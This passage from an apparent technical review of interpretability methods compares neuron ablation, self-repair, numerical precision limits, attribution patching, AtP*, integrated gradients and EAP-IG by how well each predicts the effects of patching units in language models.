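The full group was rarely needed to flip an answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that flipped the answer had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma, and for some other questions one neuron was enough. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers the full group flipped in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma.

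An answer flips as soon as the change from patching exceeds the original margin, and patching the full group typically changed the margin by 1.5 to 1.9 times its original size. When joint effects fall short of the sum of single effects, two separate subsets can each exceed the margin even though the whole group does not reach twice the margin. This explains the flips more simply than redundancy like that in the toy network, where either unit is enough for the full output. If the neurons had been backing each other up, patching several together would have done more than the sum of their single effects, but the subsets had on average about 80% of that sum.

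Separate subsets could flip the answer more often when the model was less confident. They could do so in 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. (Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.) The question "Which neurons are needed to flip the answer?" can therefore have several correct answers, even though each neuron's effect on the margin is still a single, informative number. The groups also favour neurons with strong individual effects, so the study would tend to miss neurons that have backups.

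### Self-repair

Most evidence that units back each other up comes from attention layers. McGrath and colleagues studied a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each layer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer by converting the layer's own output into logits, and the total effect by resample ablation.

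For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. After the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution to the same answer, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, and they lowered it less when the attention layer supporting that answer was ablated.

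The total effect is then

total effect = direct effect + response of later layers.

Suppose a layer contributes 2 logits to the right answer. Ablating it has a direct effect of −2, but if later layers restore 1.4 logits, the total effect is −0.6. This matches the study, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits in the middle layers, where they were strongest. The size of the direct effect also predicted the response, accounting for 92% of its variance at layer 23 of 32.

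McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show that a total effect of zero can arise in two ways. The output is y = x + f, where x is a unit whose normal value is u and f is the contribution of later units. In self-repair, f is 0 when x equals u and becomes u when x is ablated, so y is always u. In erasure, f is always −x, so y is always 0. Ablating x doesn't change y in either case, even though x normally supplies the entire output in self-repair and none of it in erasure.

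The cause of self-repair is unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested that the backup heads they found might result from dropout, which favors networks with spare components. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would have an effect similar to that of dropout.

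The exact effect of ablating a unit is still well defined when the network self-repairs, but it can be a poor guide to how much the unit contributes in the intact network. A layer with a direct effect of −2 and 70% repair ranks below a layer with a direct effect of −0.8 and no repair when layers are ranked by ablation effect. McGrath and colleagues warn that the more important components may be the most robust to ablation.

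The order of ablation matters too. A backup unit may score close to zero in the intact network and much higher without the unit it backs up. Locality requires all other units to be intact, so the score from the intact network applies. But a procedure that removes units one after another without restoring them measures every unit after the first in an already altered network.

Freezing all later units would prevent repair, but it would also remove every indirect effect. This would understate the importance of early layers, which in this model had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A researcher who suspects self-repair can report both the direct and total effects. The repair was usually incomplete, so the total effect still contains some signal about each layer.

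There is less evidence for single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Backups would explain this, but so would many neurons each contributing a little. Comparing a group's joint effect with the sum of its members' single effects can distinguish the two explanations, because backups make the joint effect larger than the sum. For Yavuz's neurons, the joint effect was smaller than the sum. Near-complete cancellation can still happen with single neurons, as it did for two of those that Kramár and colleagues examined.

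### When the effect is smaller than the measurement error

Rounding of the numbers in a neural network limits how small an effect a researcher can measure. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight binary digits of precision, in which values between 16 and 32 can change only in steps of 0.125. In the 32-bit format, float32, which has 24 binary digits of precision, the step is about 0.000002. In the study of two-fact questions, which used bfloat16, Yavuz repeated some interventions with a different batch size, which should make no difference. The results differed by up to 0.125 logits in one model and up to 0.5 in another.

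In Mishra's experiment, the median effect of ablating a single neuron was a change in loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, about a quarter of the measurement floor. The floor was the change of about 10⁻⁴ caused by a sham perturbation the size of a rounding error. The model was a small version of Qwen with 250,880 neurons, trained to reproduce the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The loss was averaged over the reasoning text in the model's own correct solutions to school mathematics problems.

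The rankings from the two halves of the data were no more consistent for groups of three neurons (correlation −0.366) than for single neurons. They were only weakly consistent for groups of 30 (0.367). They became reproducible for groups of about 100, the smallest size whose effects exceeded those of the sham perturbation.

The sum of the single effects was also negative for all 50 groups of 100, while the joint effect was usually positive. Mishra concludes that single-neuron attribution is "numerically ill-posed at this scale, independent of estimator".

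Mishra had good reason to measure the loss on the reasoning text. Mishra first tried the loss on the final answer, but the reasoning text had already stated the answer, so the model predicted it almost perfectly, leaving little loss for an ablation to change. When Mishra removed attention heads in order of their answer-based scores, two models with 1.5 billion parameters lost 28 and 32 percentage points more accuracy than with scores from the reasoning text. So an output metric can also be too insensitive to show an effect that matters.

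### Is single-neuron attribution ill-posed?

Part of Mishra's conclusion depends on bfloat16, because the floor of 10⁻⁴ is set by the number format and the amount of averaging, not by the neurons. In float32, rounding steps are 65,536 times finer, so a true effect of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ should be well above the rounding error. Yavuz also found bfloat16 too coarse for the effects of single neurons and reran the study of capital cities in float32.

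Rounding could also explain the disagreement in sign if all the single effects share the same error. Independent errors would make some of the 50 sums positive and others negative, but all 50 are negative. Each single effect is the loss after ablation minus the loss of the same unmodified run. If rounding made the unmodified loss too high by 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, each single effect would be too low by that amount, and a sum of 100 would be too low by 0.0024. The joint effect of the group would include the error only once.

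The sizes that Mishra reports fit this explanation. The joint effects had a median size of about a tenth of the summed effects. If the sums were near −0.0024, the joint effects would be around 0.00025 in size, above the floor and therefore more trustworthy than the single effects. Real cancellation is still possible, and repeating the test in float32 would show which explanation is right.

The two halves of the data might still disagree at higher precision. If a neuron raises the loss on some problems and lowers it on others, its average effect may be close to zero and depend on which problems are in the sample. The average is then unstable even though the effect on each prompt is well defined.

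Averaging over all the reasoning text makes this more likely, because a neuron may matter at only a few tokens. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Zeroing the weakest 92% of activations in the parts of the model they tested raised the loss by only 2.9%.

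Suppose that a neuron's entire effect comes from 6% of the tokens. Measuring only those tokens would make an average effect of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ about 17 times larger, or 4 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging over fewer tokens also leaves more rounding error. If the errors at different tokens are independent, the rounding-error floor would rise about fourfold, also to 4 × 10⁻⁴. Choosing the right tokens would therefore raise the effect from a quarter of the floor to roughly equal to it, but measuring a typical neuron's effect would still require higher numerical precision.

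The benefit may be smaller in a model the size of Mishra's. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study of 23 models, measured the share of neurons that must be kept at each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. So influence appears to be less concentrated in small models, and it was less concentrated in every Gemma model than in the one Tigges and colleagues tested.

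Mishra specifies mean ablation for attention heads but does not say what value replaced the activations of neurons. If it was the mean, ablation should have little effect at most tokens, because a neuron already close to its average activation hardly changes. Patching from a contrasting prompt can change the activation much more, at a token where the researcher has reason to think it matters.

Mishra's own results suggest that some single neurons have measurable effects. On a sample of neurons from different parts of the ranking, attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true ablation. It would not agree that well if the ablation results were only noise. The correlation is still too low for a precise ranking, and Mishra treats it as a failed validation.

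In another test, ablating the top-ranked 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups of 1% to 10% of neurons raised it by at most 0.085. If the top 1% means about 2,500 of the model's 250,880 neurons, the increase averages 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ per neuron, nearly three times the floor. This average is only a rough estimate of a single neuron's effect, because joint effects need not divide evenly among neurons.

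Experiments in float32 support this. In Yavuz's study of capital cities, the single-neuron effects added up almost exactly to the joint effects, and the same neuron ranked first on all ten original questions and all ten new ones. Zhang and colleagues used float32 measurements of single neurons on individual prompts as their ground truth in models with up to 32 billion parameters. Some neurons have effects large enough to measure even in bfloat16, such as those in Yavuz's second study that each flipped an answer on their own.

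Mishra's claim is therefore too broad for single-neuron attribution in general, though it may hold for the average effect of a typical neuron on a long text. Yavuz's neurons were among the strongest in their layers, and an effect measured precisely on one prompt may not represent a dataset. When two neurons have effects below the floor, ablation ranks them arbitrarily, so a measure that needs less compute should not be penalized for ranking them differently. A sham perturbation and a comparison between two halves of the data would identify most of these cases before anyone uses the ablation results as a reference.

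## How well does one gradient predict the effect of an ablation?

Attribution patching estimates the exact effect of replacing a unit without making the replacement. It treats the output metric as a straight line, so that the effect is the slope of the line times the change in activation. The formula comes from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by adding up powers of the distance from that point. For a neuron with activation a,

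M(a + δ) = M(a) + M′(a)δ + ½M″(a)δ² + …

Here M′ is the gradient and M″ is the rate at which the gradient itself changes. Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the exact effect Δ on the left. Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right:

estimated Δ = M′(a) × δ.

For an attention head, whose activation is a vector, the estimate multiplies the change in each entry by that entry's gradient and adds the results.

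The estimate is exact if M changes linearly as the activation moves from its old value to its new one. Otherwise, for small δ, the error is roughly proportional to δ², so halving δ cuts the error to about a quarter. But in an ablation, the replacement value determines δ, which is often large.

### Why one backward pass is enough

A backward pass can score every unit because it reuses the gradients of later units to compute those of earlier ones. If raising unit a by 1 raises a later unit b by 2, and raising b by 1 raises M by 3, then the gradient for a is 2 × 3 = 6. When a affects M by several routes, the pass adds their contributions.

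One backward pass can compute the gradients for all the units because they all come from the same unmodified run. Exact ablation takes more computation because each replacement changes the activations of later units, which the researcher then has to recompute.

In *Attribution Patching*, the post that named the method, Nanda estimated how much faster it is than ordinary patching for GPT-2 XL. The model has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each one at each of 100 tokens takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching needs three passes, which take about as long as four forward passes, so it is about 30,000 times faster.

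The formula is much older than attribution patching. In 1988, Michael Mozer and Paul Smolensky wanted to remove the least useful units from small networks. They multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient, normally 1, and asked how much the network's error would grow if the coefficient fell to 0. They estimated this from the derivative of the error with respect to the coefficient, which avoided testing every unit. That derivative equals the unit's activation times its gradient, which is the attribution patching estimate for zero ablation, apart from the sign. In 2017, Pavlo Molchanov and colleagues used the size of the same product to decide which filters to remove from image classifiers. Kramár and colleagues count this work among the forerunners of attribution patching. Nanda applied the idea to activation patching and used it to locate behaviour instead of shrinking the network.

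### The same intervention, estimated less accurately

Attribution patching has locality because a unit's score depends only on what determines its exact effect. The gradient also accounts for how later units respond, but only to first order. The method has clarity because the estimate and the exact effect refer to the same intervention. It is mostly well-posed, since a smooth function has exactly one gradient at each point. It is less accurate than ablation.

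In the two toy networks from earlier, M = min(1, a + b) and M = ab, the gradient predicts the effect of zeroing one unit exactly, because M changes linearly as that unit goes from 1 to 0 and the other stays at 1. With both units at 1, the gradient for each unit is 0 in the first network and 1 in the second, and so are the estimated and real drops from zeroing it. The estimates therefore fail completeness in the same way as the real drops.

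Some choices in applying the method change what the score measures. To score a unit over many prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of the estimates, so positive and negative estimates don't cancel. A unit that helps on half the prompts and hurts on the other half then gets a high score, even though its average effect is close to zero. The score also no longer shows which way the unit pushes the output.

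### Saturation

The estimate can be far off when the gradient at the starting point differs greatly from the gradient over the rest of the range. Suppose M = tanh(3a), where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. At a = 1, M is 0.995 and the curve is almost flat, with a gradient of 0.030. Ablating the unit takes a from 1 to 0, which lowers M by 0.995, to 0, while the drop estimated from the gradient is only 0.030.

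| Change in a | Exact effect | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.99 | −0.00031 | −0.00030 |
| 1 to 0.9 | −0.0040 | −0.0030 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| 0 to 1 | +0.995 | +3.000 |

The estimate is nearly right for a tiny change but 33 times too small for the full ablation, because the gradient describes only the flat part of the curve. The error can't be detected from the estimate alone, since −0.030 is what one would expect for an unimportant unit. In the opposite direction, the estimate is three times too large because the starting point is the steepest part of the curve.

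Nanda suggested using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then checking the highest-scoring units with activation patching. This check exposes overestimated units, but a researcher would never check an important unit that scored near zero, so Nanda considered false negatives much worse than false positives. He also argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching fails too. Saturation is a counterexample, since replacing the activation gives the right answer of −0.995.

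Saturation can matter or not depending on whether a researcher reads a neuron's activation before or after the activation function. A neuron adds up its inputs and passes the total through this curved function. Replacing the total with its value from another prompt has the same effect as replacing the neuron's output with its output on that prompt. The gradient estimates of that effect differ because only the estimate based on the total has to approximate the activation function by a straight line. If the neuron's output were tanh(3a) and M equaled that output, an estimate based on the output would be exact. Kramár and colleagues use the output for this reason.

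### Saturated attention

Attention heads contain a saturating function, softmax, that a researcher cannot avoid so easily. At each token, a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It compares one token's query with another token's key to get a score for how much the first token attends to the second. Softmax turns the scores for all available tokens into attention weights that add up to 1. The head's output is the average of the tokens' values, weighted by attention.

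If only one key changes, the weight on its token follows the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the token's score relative to the combined scores of the others. If the contrasting prompt's key lowers s from 6 to −6, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. The gradient at s = 6 predicts a change of −0.030. The numbers match those in the tanh example because the two curves have the same shape.

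If a head attends almost entirely to one token, attribution patching can miss the key or query responsible. Kramár and colleagues found many such cases in Pythia-12B, the largest of a family of open language models. They treated each head's query, key, value and output as separate units, and ranked the units by estimated effect and by exact effect. Many of the units that had large exact effects but ranked low by estimate were queries and keys whose replacement greatly changed the attention weights.

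Their repair recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. For a query, it has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts, storing the queries from the contrasting prompt and the keys and attention weights from the original.
2. Combine the contrasting query with the original keys and apply softmax, which gives the attention weights that the patch would produce.
3. Subtract the original weights.
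4. Multiply each difference by the gradient of M with respect to that weight, and add up the results.

In the example, step 3 gives −0.995, the true change, instead of −0.030. The estimate can still be wrong if later layers respond nonlinearly to the new attention weights.

Keys take more work because the key at one token affects the attention of every later token, so the repair has to add up the estimates over all of those tokens' queries. For a prompt of T tokens, the obvious calculation takes a number of steps proportional to T³, because each of the T keys changes up to T sets of weights with up to T entries each. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to T². When one token's score changes, the weights on the other tokens keep the same proportions to each other, so the new weight on that token determines all the rest. Repairing every query and key in the model then takes less computation than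 two forward passes.

### Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

When a unit's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, a small error in one of them can be large compared with the total. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is +0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, a tenth of the true value.

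Kramár and colleagues address this with a method called GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's output at its original value, so the estimate leaves out every path through the layer. They then add up the absolute values of these estimates and divide by one less than the number of layers, because dropping the unit's own layer always gives zero.

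Suppose the unit in the example belongs to a 24-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Dropping that layer removes the cancellation and gives an estimate of 1.00. Dropping the unit's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 leaves the estimate at 0.01. The score is (1.00 + 0.22)/23 = 0.053. This is about half of the true effect, but it is five times the original estimate and moves the unit up the list.

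GradDrop needs one backward pass per layer, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the work. For 24 layers, that is equivalent to 12.5 backward passes instead of one. Its score averages absolute values over several altered networks, so it has no sign and does not predict the result of any single intervention. It is therefore useful only for deciding which units to test. The softmax repair avoids the extra backward passes and still estimates the signed effect of the original patch.

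Cancellation between direct and indirect effects does not explain everything that GradDrop corrected. Of the three neurons with the most striking improvements, two had direct effects much larger than their total effects, as expected, but the third had no direct effect. Its indirect effects could have cancelled each other, which GradDrop would also disrupt.

### The 2024 experiments

Kramár and colleagues call the combination of the two repairs AtP*. They tested AtP* and plain attribution patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, using the negative log-probability of the correct next token as the output metric. One prompt pair required the model to name a city's country, with Barcelona in the original prompt and Beijing in the contrasting one. Another was an IOI pair, and a third consisted of two unrelated snippets of text. The researchers also used a set of 120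 IOI pairs and a set of 100 pairs in which the model had to choose between "a" and "an".

Kramár and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to find the units with the largest exact effects. The procedure ranks all units by their estimated effects, then patches them one at a time from the top. If the third most important unit is ranked 500th, finding the top three takes 500 runs plus the compute for the estimates. An oracle that already knew the right order would need three runs. Kramár and colleagues averaged the compute needed to find different numbers of top units, giving similar weight to each order of magnitude, and divided the result by the compute the oracle would need.

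Plain attribution patching did better than every alternative tested, including patching units in groups. The repairs helped further, and the softmax repair accounted for most of the improvement for attention units on the city prompt. AtP* needed much less computation to find 90% of the top units than to find all of them, so a small minority of units accounted for most of the remaining computation. The methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated snippets, which suggests that they don't depend on a carefully matched contrasting prompt.

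GradDrop had more mixed results. On single prompt pairs, it found some important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed, but when there were few such neurons to find, its extra backward passes added compute for little gain. It also helped less when results were averaged over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend full AtP* for a single pair, but for a set of pairs they recommend only the softmax repair for attention units and plain attribution patching for neurons.

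These experiments tested rankings, not the size of the estimates, and counted false positives only through the extra runs needed to rule them out. On IOI, AtP* did notably worse when the researchers patched activations from the original prompt into the contrasting one, as Nanda's version of attribution patching does, than when they patched the other way round. This difference remains unexplained. Since AtP* may still miss some units, Kramár and colleagues also provide a statistical check that patches random subsets of the low-ranked units.

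### How large the errors are

In 2026, Zhang and Wang measured the errors. In one set of tests, they replaced one token near the start of a factual prompt with a random token and used the log-probability of the right answer as the metric. They compared the estimates with exact patching for several kinds of unit and for larger parts of the network.

| What the patch replaces | Models tested | Median relative error |
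|---|---|---|
| Attention head output | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Gemma-2-2B | 4% to 7% |
| Neuron, after its activation function | Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 4% to 6% |
| Neuron, before its activation function | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B | 33% to 35% |
| Whole residual stream after a layer | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M | 42% to 45% |
| Whole MLP layer output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% |

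The results agree with Nanda's original advice that the approximation is decent for "small" activations such as head outputs and bad for "big" ones such as the residual stream. Replacing one head's output only slightly changes the sum that later layers take as input, while replacing the residual stream changes the whole sum.

The gap between the two rows for neurons supports reading the activation after the activation function rather than before it. The exact effect is the same either way, so the extra error from reading it before should come from approximating the activation function. Zhang and Wang conclude from a second-order analysis that most attribution patching error comes from nonlinearity in later layers, not at the unit itself. This is hard to reconcile with the gap, at least for neurons read before the activation function.

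The replacement value also affects accuracy. Zhang and Wang repeated the comparison on five model-task pairs. The median error was between 9% and 19% when they replaced activations with zero, and between 5% and 17% when they replaced them with activations from another prompt.

A small median error can hide large errors for the most important units. For each model and task, Zhang and Wang took the five attention heads with the largest exact effects and divided their average error by the full range of exact effects. This top-5 error was 15–22% for IOI, 7–44% for Greater-Than, and 42–69% for factual completion. The method of calculation doesn't explain why these figures are so much higher than the medians, because dividing by the full range makes the top-5 error smaller. Most heads have effects close to zero, so the range is at least about as large as the largest single effect.

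Error did not consistently rise or fall with model size. On factual completion, the top-5 error was 69% for Pythia-410M, 52% for Gemma-2-2B, 53% for Llama-3.1-8B and 61% for Gemma-2-9B.

Attribution patching can be good at choosing which heads to examine even when it measures their effects poorly. Zhang and Wang compared the order of the estimates with the order of the exact effects using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It ranged from 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI to 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion, where the estimates put about 86% of all pairs of heads in the right order. The top-5 error for that model and task was still 52%.

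Attribution patching can still miss individual heads that matter. On IOI in GPT-2 small, it found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects. It missed head 11 in layer 4, which helps detect that a name occurs twice. The head's exact effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but its estimated effect was 0.174, which ranked 27th.

In another study of GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error on test prompts. Each component's errors were similar on other prompts and tended to have the same sign, so averaging over more prompts will not remove them the way it would remove random errors.

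Zhang and Wang also tested a version of AtP* that they wrote from the published description. In Pythia-410M, it reduced the median error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads, but only from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons before their activation function. These results are weak evidence about the original method, because Zhang and Wang describe GradDrop differently from Kramár and colleagues and state that AtP* needs only a single backward pass.

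### Accuracy varies between models

A good result in one model does not guarantee one in another model with a similar purpose. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They changed the instruction, for instance by swapping "left" and "right", then patched the output of whole attention layers in the part of the model that generates movements and measured the error in the predicted movement.

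In GR00T N1.7, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.946. In π0.5 it was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst failures came from swapped directions. In four layers of π0.5, the exact effects were strongly negative, around −0.05 to −0.35, but the estimates were slightly positive, between 0.0002 and 0.0013. Excluding the swapped directions raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.097 to only 0.251.

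Nanda expected the approximation to be poor for large components, and a whole layer is one, so the result in π0.5 is weaker evidence against using it for single heads or neurons. But the approximation worked well for the same kind of patch in GR00T. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that researchers should not assume that because the method is reliable in one architecture, it will be reliable in another. Comparing a few dozen estimates with exact patches would have revealed the difference between these two models.

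### From single effects to circuits

Researchers often use attribution patching to find a circuit, a subset of a model's units and connections that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. Edge attribution patching applies the same approximation to the connections between units, which far outnumber the units. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), Syed, Rager and Conmy reported that edge attribution patching did better than all existing automatic methods for finding circuits.

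Gradient-based approximations have not worked everywhere. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied why language models make mistakes when closing parentheses in code, and looked for circuits in seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. In preliminary tests, edge attribution patching and similar approximations did not produce circuits with reasonable faithfulness, meaning that too little of the model's behaviour remained when only the circuit was intact. They patched attention heads exactly instead, and kept all the MLP layers in the circuit because testing neurons as well would have taken too much computation.

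Rai and colleagues give no figures for the failed attempts, so we can't tell how far the approximations fell short or in which models. Some of the difficulty may come from the task. Even with exact patching, several circuits needed very many heads to reach a faithfulness of 0.9, counting each head separately at each token. CodeLlama-7b needed only 5 to close three parentheses, but GPT-2 Medium needed 3,454, and GPT-2 XL needed 8,179 to close two. When a behaviour depends on thousands of small contributions, a ranking has to be accurate far down the list, and even perfect estimates of each head's individual effect would leave out the interactions between heads.

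## Do integrated gradients and second derivatives make the prediction accurate?

Attribution patching relies on a single gradient, and researchers have tried two ways to correct for this. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between a unit's original and ablated values, while a second-order correction uses the second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient changes. Either can predict the effect of ablating one unit very accurately. But most versions change all the units together so that they can score every unit in a few passes, and their scores no longer estimate the effect of ablating one unit alone.

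### Integrating over a single unit

Suppose a researcher moves one unit gradually from a to a + δ, keeping the input fixed and letting later units respond as usual. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the small changes in M along the way add up to the total change:

Δ = δ × (the average of M′ between a and a + δ).

This is the exact effect of replacing the activation. The only error comes from averaging the gradient over a limited number of points.

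Integrated gradients can be accurate with only a few points. In the saturated example M = tanh(3a), ablation takes a from 1 to 0 and lowers M by 0.995, but the gradient at a = 1 predicts a drop of only 0.030. If we divide the range into five equal parts, the gradients at their midpoints, a = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, are 0.054, 0.175, 0.542, 1.461 and 2.745. Their average is 0.995, so the estimated effect is −0.995, which is correct to three decimal places.

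Every unit needs its own series of runs. Zhang and Wang used this method as a baseline, with ten points for each attention head. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so one prompt takes 10,240 forward and backward passes. They put the total at about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. Patching the same heads exactly takes only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, because the exact effect depends only on M at the two ends of the path. Integrating over single units never saves compute compared with ablation, but it gives the value that an accurate gradient method should converge to.

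### Moving all the units together

To score all units at once, researchers usually move the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, which changes every activation. Computing gradients at ten points along this path takes ten forward and backward passes, however many units the model has. But each unit's gradient then depends on how much the other units' activations have changed.

For example, in the toy network M = ab, both units start at 1 and ablation sets them to 0. If only a moves, b stays at 1, so the gradient for a stays at 1 and a's score is a drop of 1. If both move together, the gradient for a, which equals b, falls steadily from 1 to 0. Its average is ½, so each unit's score is a drop of ½.

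| Drop credited to each unit | M = ab | M = min(1, a + b) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 1 | 0 |
| Integration with one unit moving | 1 | 0 |
| Integration with both units moving | ½ | ½ |

The shared path satisfies completeness but not locality. The two scores of 1/2 add up to the total drop of 1. Like Shapley values, the shared path gives both networks the same scores.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values differ when the units in a product have different exponents. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), a theoretical paper on how attribution methods divide up interactions, shows that integrated gradients along a straight path shared by the units splits a product in proportion to the exponents. For M = a¹⁰⁰b with a baseline of zero, a receives 100/101 of the total and b receives 1/101, while Shapley values give each half. The paper describes the unequal split as fairer. But setting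 b to zero removes the whole output, so the unequal split underestimates the effect of ablating b by a factor of 101.

### Conductance and Neuron Integrated Gradients

Dhamdhere and colleagues applied the shared path to hidden units in 2018. Their measure, conductance, follows a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the actual image. At each point, it multiplies a unit's gradient by the small change in its activation since the previous point, then adds up the results.

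They illustrate saturation with a unit y = 2x that feeds into min(y, 1). (They print "max", but the argument works only with "min".) At x = 1 the output has levelled off, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching gives the unit no credit. Conductance includes the earlier part of the path, where the output was still rising, so it gives the unit a score of 1. Ablation also gives 1, because this is the only unit in the layer.

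In a layer with several units, a unit can have nonzero conductance even though ablating it has no effect. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out that a hidden unit's activation need not move in one direction along the path. Suppose the input x goes from 0 to 1, one unit b copies x, another unit c equals 4x(1 − x), and M = bc. Then c rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Patching either unit alone doesn't change M, because c is 0 on both inputs. But the conductances are +⅔ for b and −⅔ for c, which add up to the correct total change of 0 but are both wrong as predictions of patching.

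Conductance was still good at choosing groups of units. When Dhamdhere and colleagues silenced an image classifier's filters in order of conductance, the predicted label changed after an average of 3.7 filters out of 5,484. Only 3 of 100 images needed more than ten. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* reports that accuracy in another image classifier was quickly destroyed when an early layer's units were removed starting with the highest-scoring. In the second-to-last layer, the order of removal made little difference.

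The original formula added up each unit's response to every pixel separately, which took so much computation that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their ablation study to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. By the chain rule, a unit's responses to all the moving pixels add up to its own change in activation, so

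conductance = sum over steps of (gradient) × (activation now − activation one step earlier).

They called this form Neuron Integrated Gradients and compared it with DeepLIFT, an older method that passes contributions back through the network by fixed rules and needs no integration. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they reset together the 10% of neurons in a layer whose activations differed most from those on a black image, then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. DeepLIFT's average error was 8% lower than that of Neuron Integrated Gradients in the first convolutional layer and 43% lower in the second. DeepLIFT ran in 15 seconds, while ten-step integration took 564 seconds.

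Integration did not help in this test. The error from a single gradient times the change in activation was within 0.2% of the error from integration in both layers, and a hundred integration steps were no more accurate than ten. Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this, because saturation can make a single gradient much less accurate elsewhere. A drawback of DeepLIFT is that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

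### EAP-IG

In language models, the most widely used shared-path method is edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, developed it to find circuits. Two words cannot be averaged, so the method blends their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. It was designed for connections between units, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a version for a single component:

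score = (contrasting activation − original activation) × (average gradient over the blended inputs).

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the unit's whole change, whereas conductance multiplies each gradient by the change at that step. In the example with b and c, EAP-IG correctly gives c a score of 0, but it still gives b a score of size ⅔, so the scores no longer add up to the total. EAP-IG therefore guarantees neither completeness nor the exact effect of one unit. When activations move in straight lines, it gives the same scores as conductance, such as ½ for M = ab.

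Blending also makes more output metrics usable, such as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions are from its original ones. In the unmodified run, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every unit a score of 0. On a blended input, the gradient is usually not zero.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP layers. They scored the connections with one gradient, with five-step EAP-IG and with exact patching, and built circuits from the high-scoring ones. EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as single-gradient circuits on every task. The gap was large for subject–verb agreement, in which the model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". Single-gradient circuits for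 this task reproduced none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 connections, because the smaller circuits left out the essential connection from the input to the first MLP layer.

Although EAP-IG found better circuits than a single gradient did, its estimates of each connection's effect did not consistently have smaller errors, and the difference between the two methods' errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, but it ranked the full set of connections less accurately. Its ranking was generally better only among the top 50 or so connections, which matter most to a small circuit.

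Inaccurate scores can even produce a more faithful circuit. In one task, the model had to name the category of a word, such as "gems" for diamonds. With KL divergence as the metric, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, while circuits based on exact patching did worse. Hanna and colleagues suspect that EAP-IG had missed important heads that lower performance on the task. On IOI, exact patching did better. Its circuits passed 0.8 faithfulness, while those from either gradient method levelled off at about 0.6 when the metric was the logit difference.

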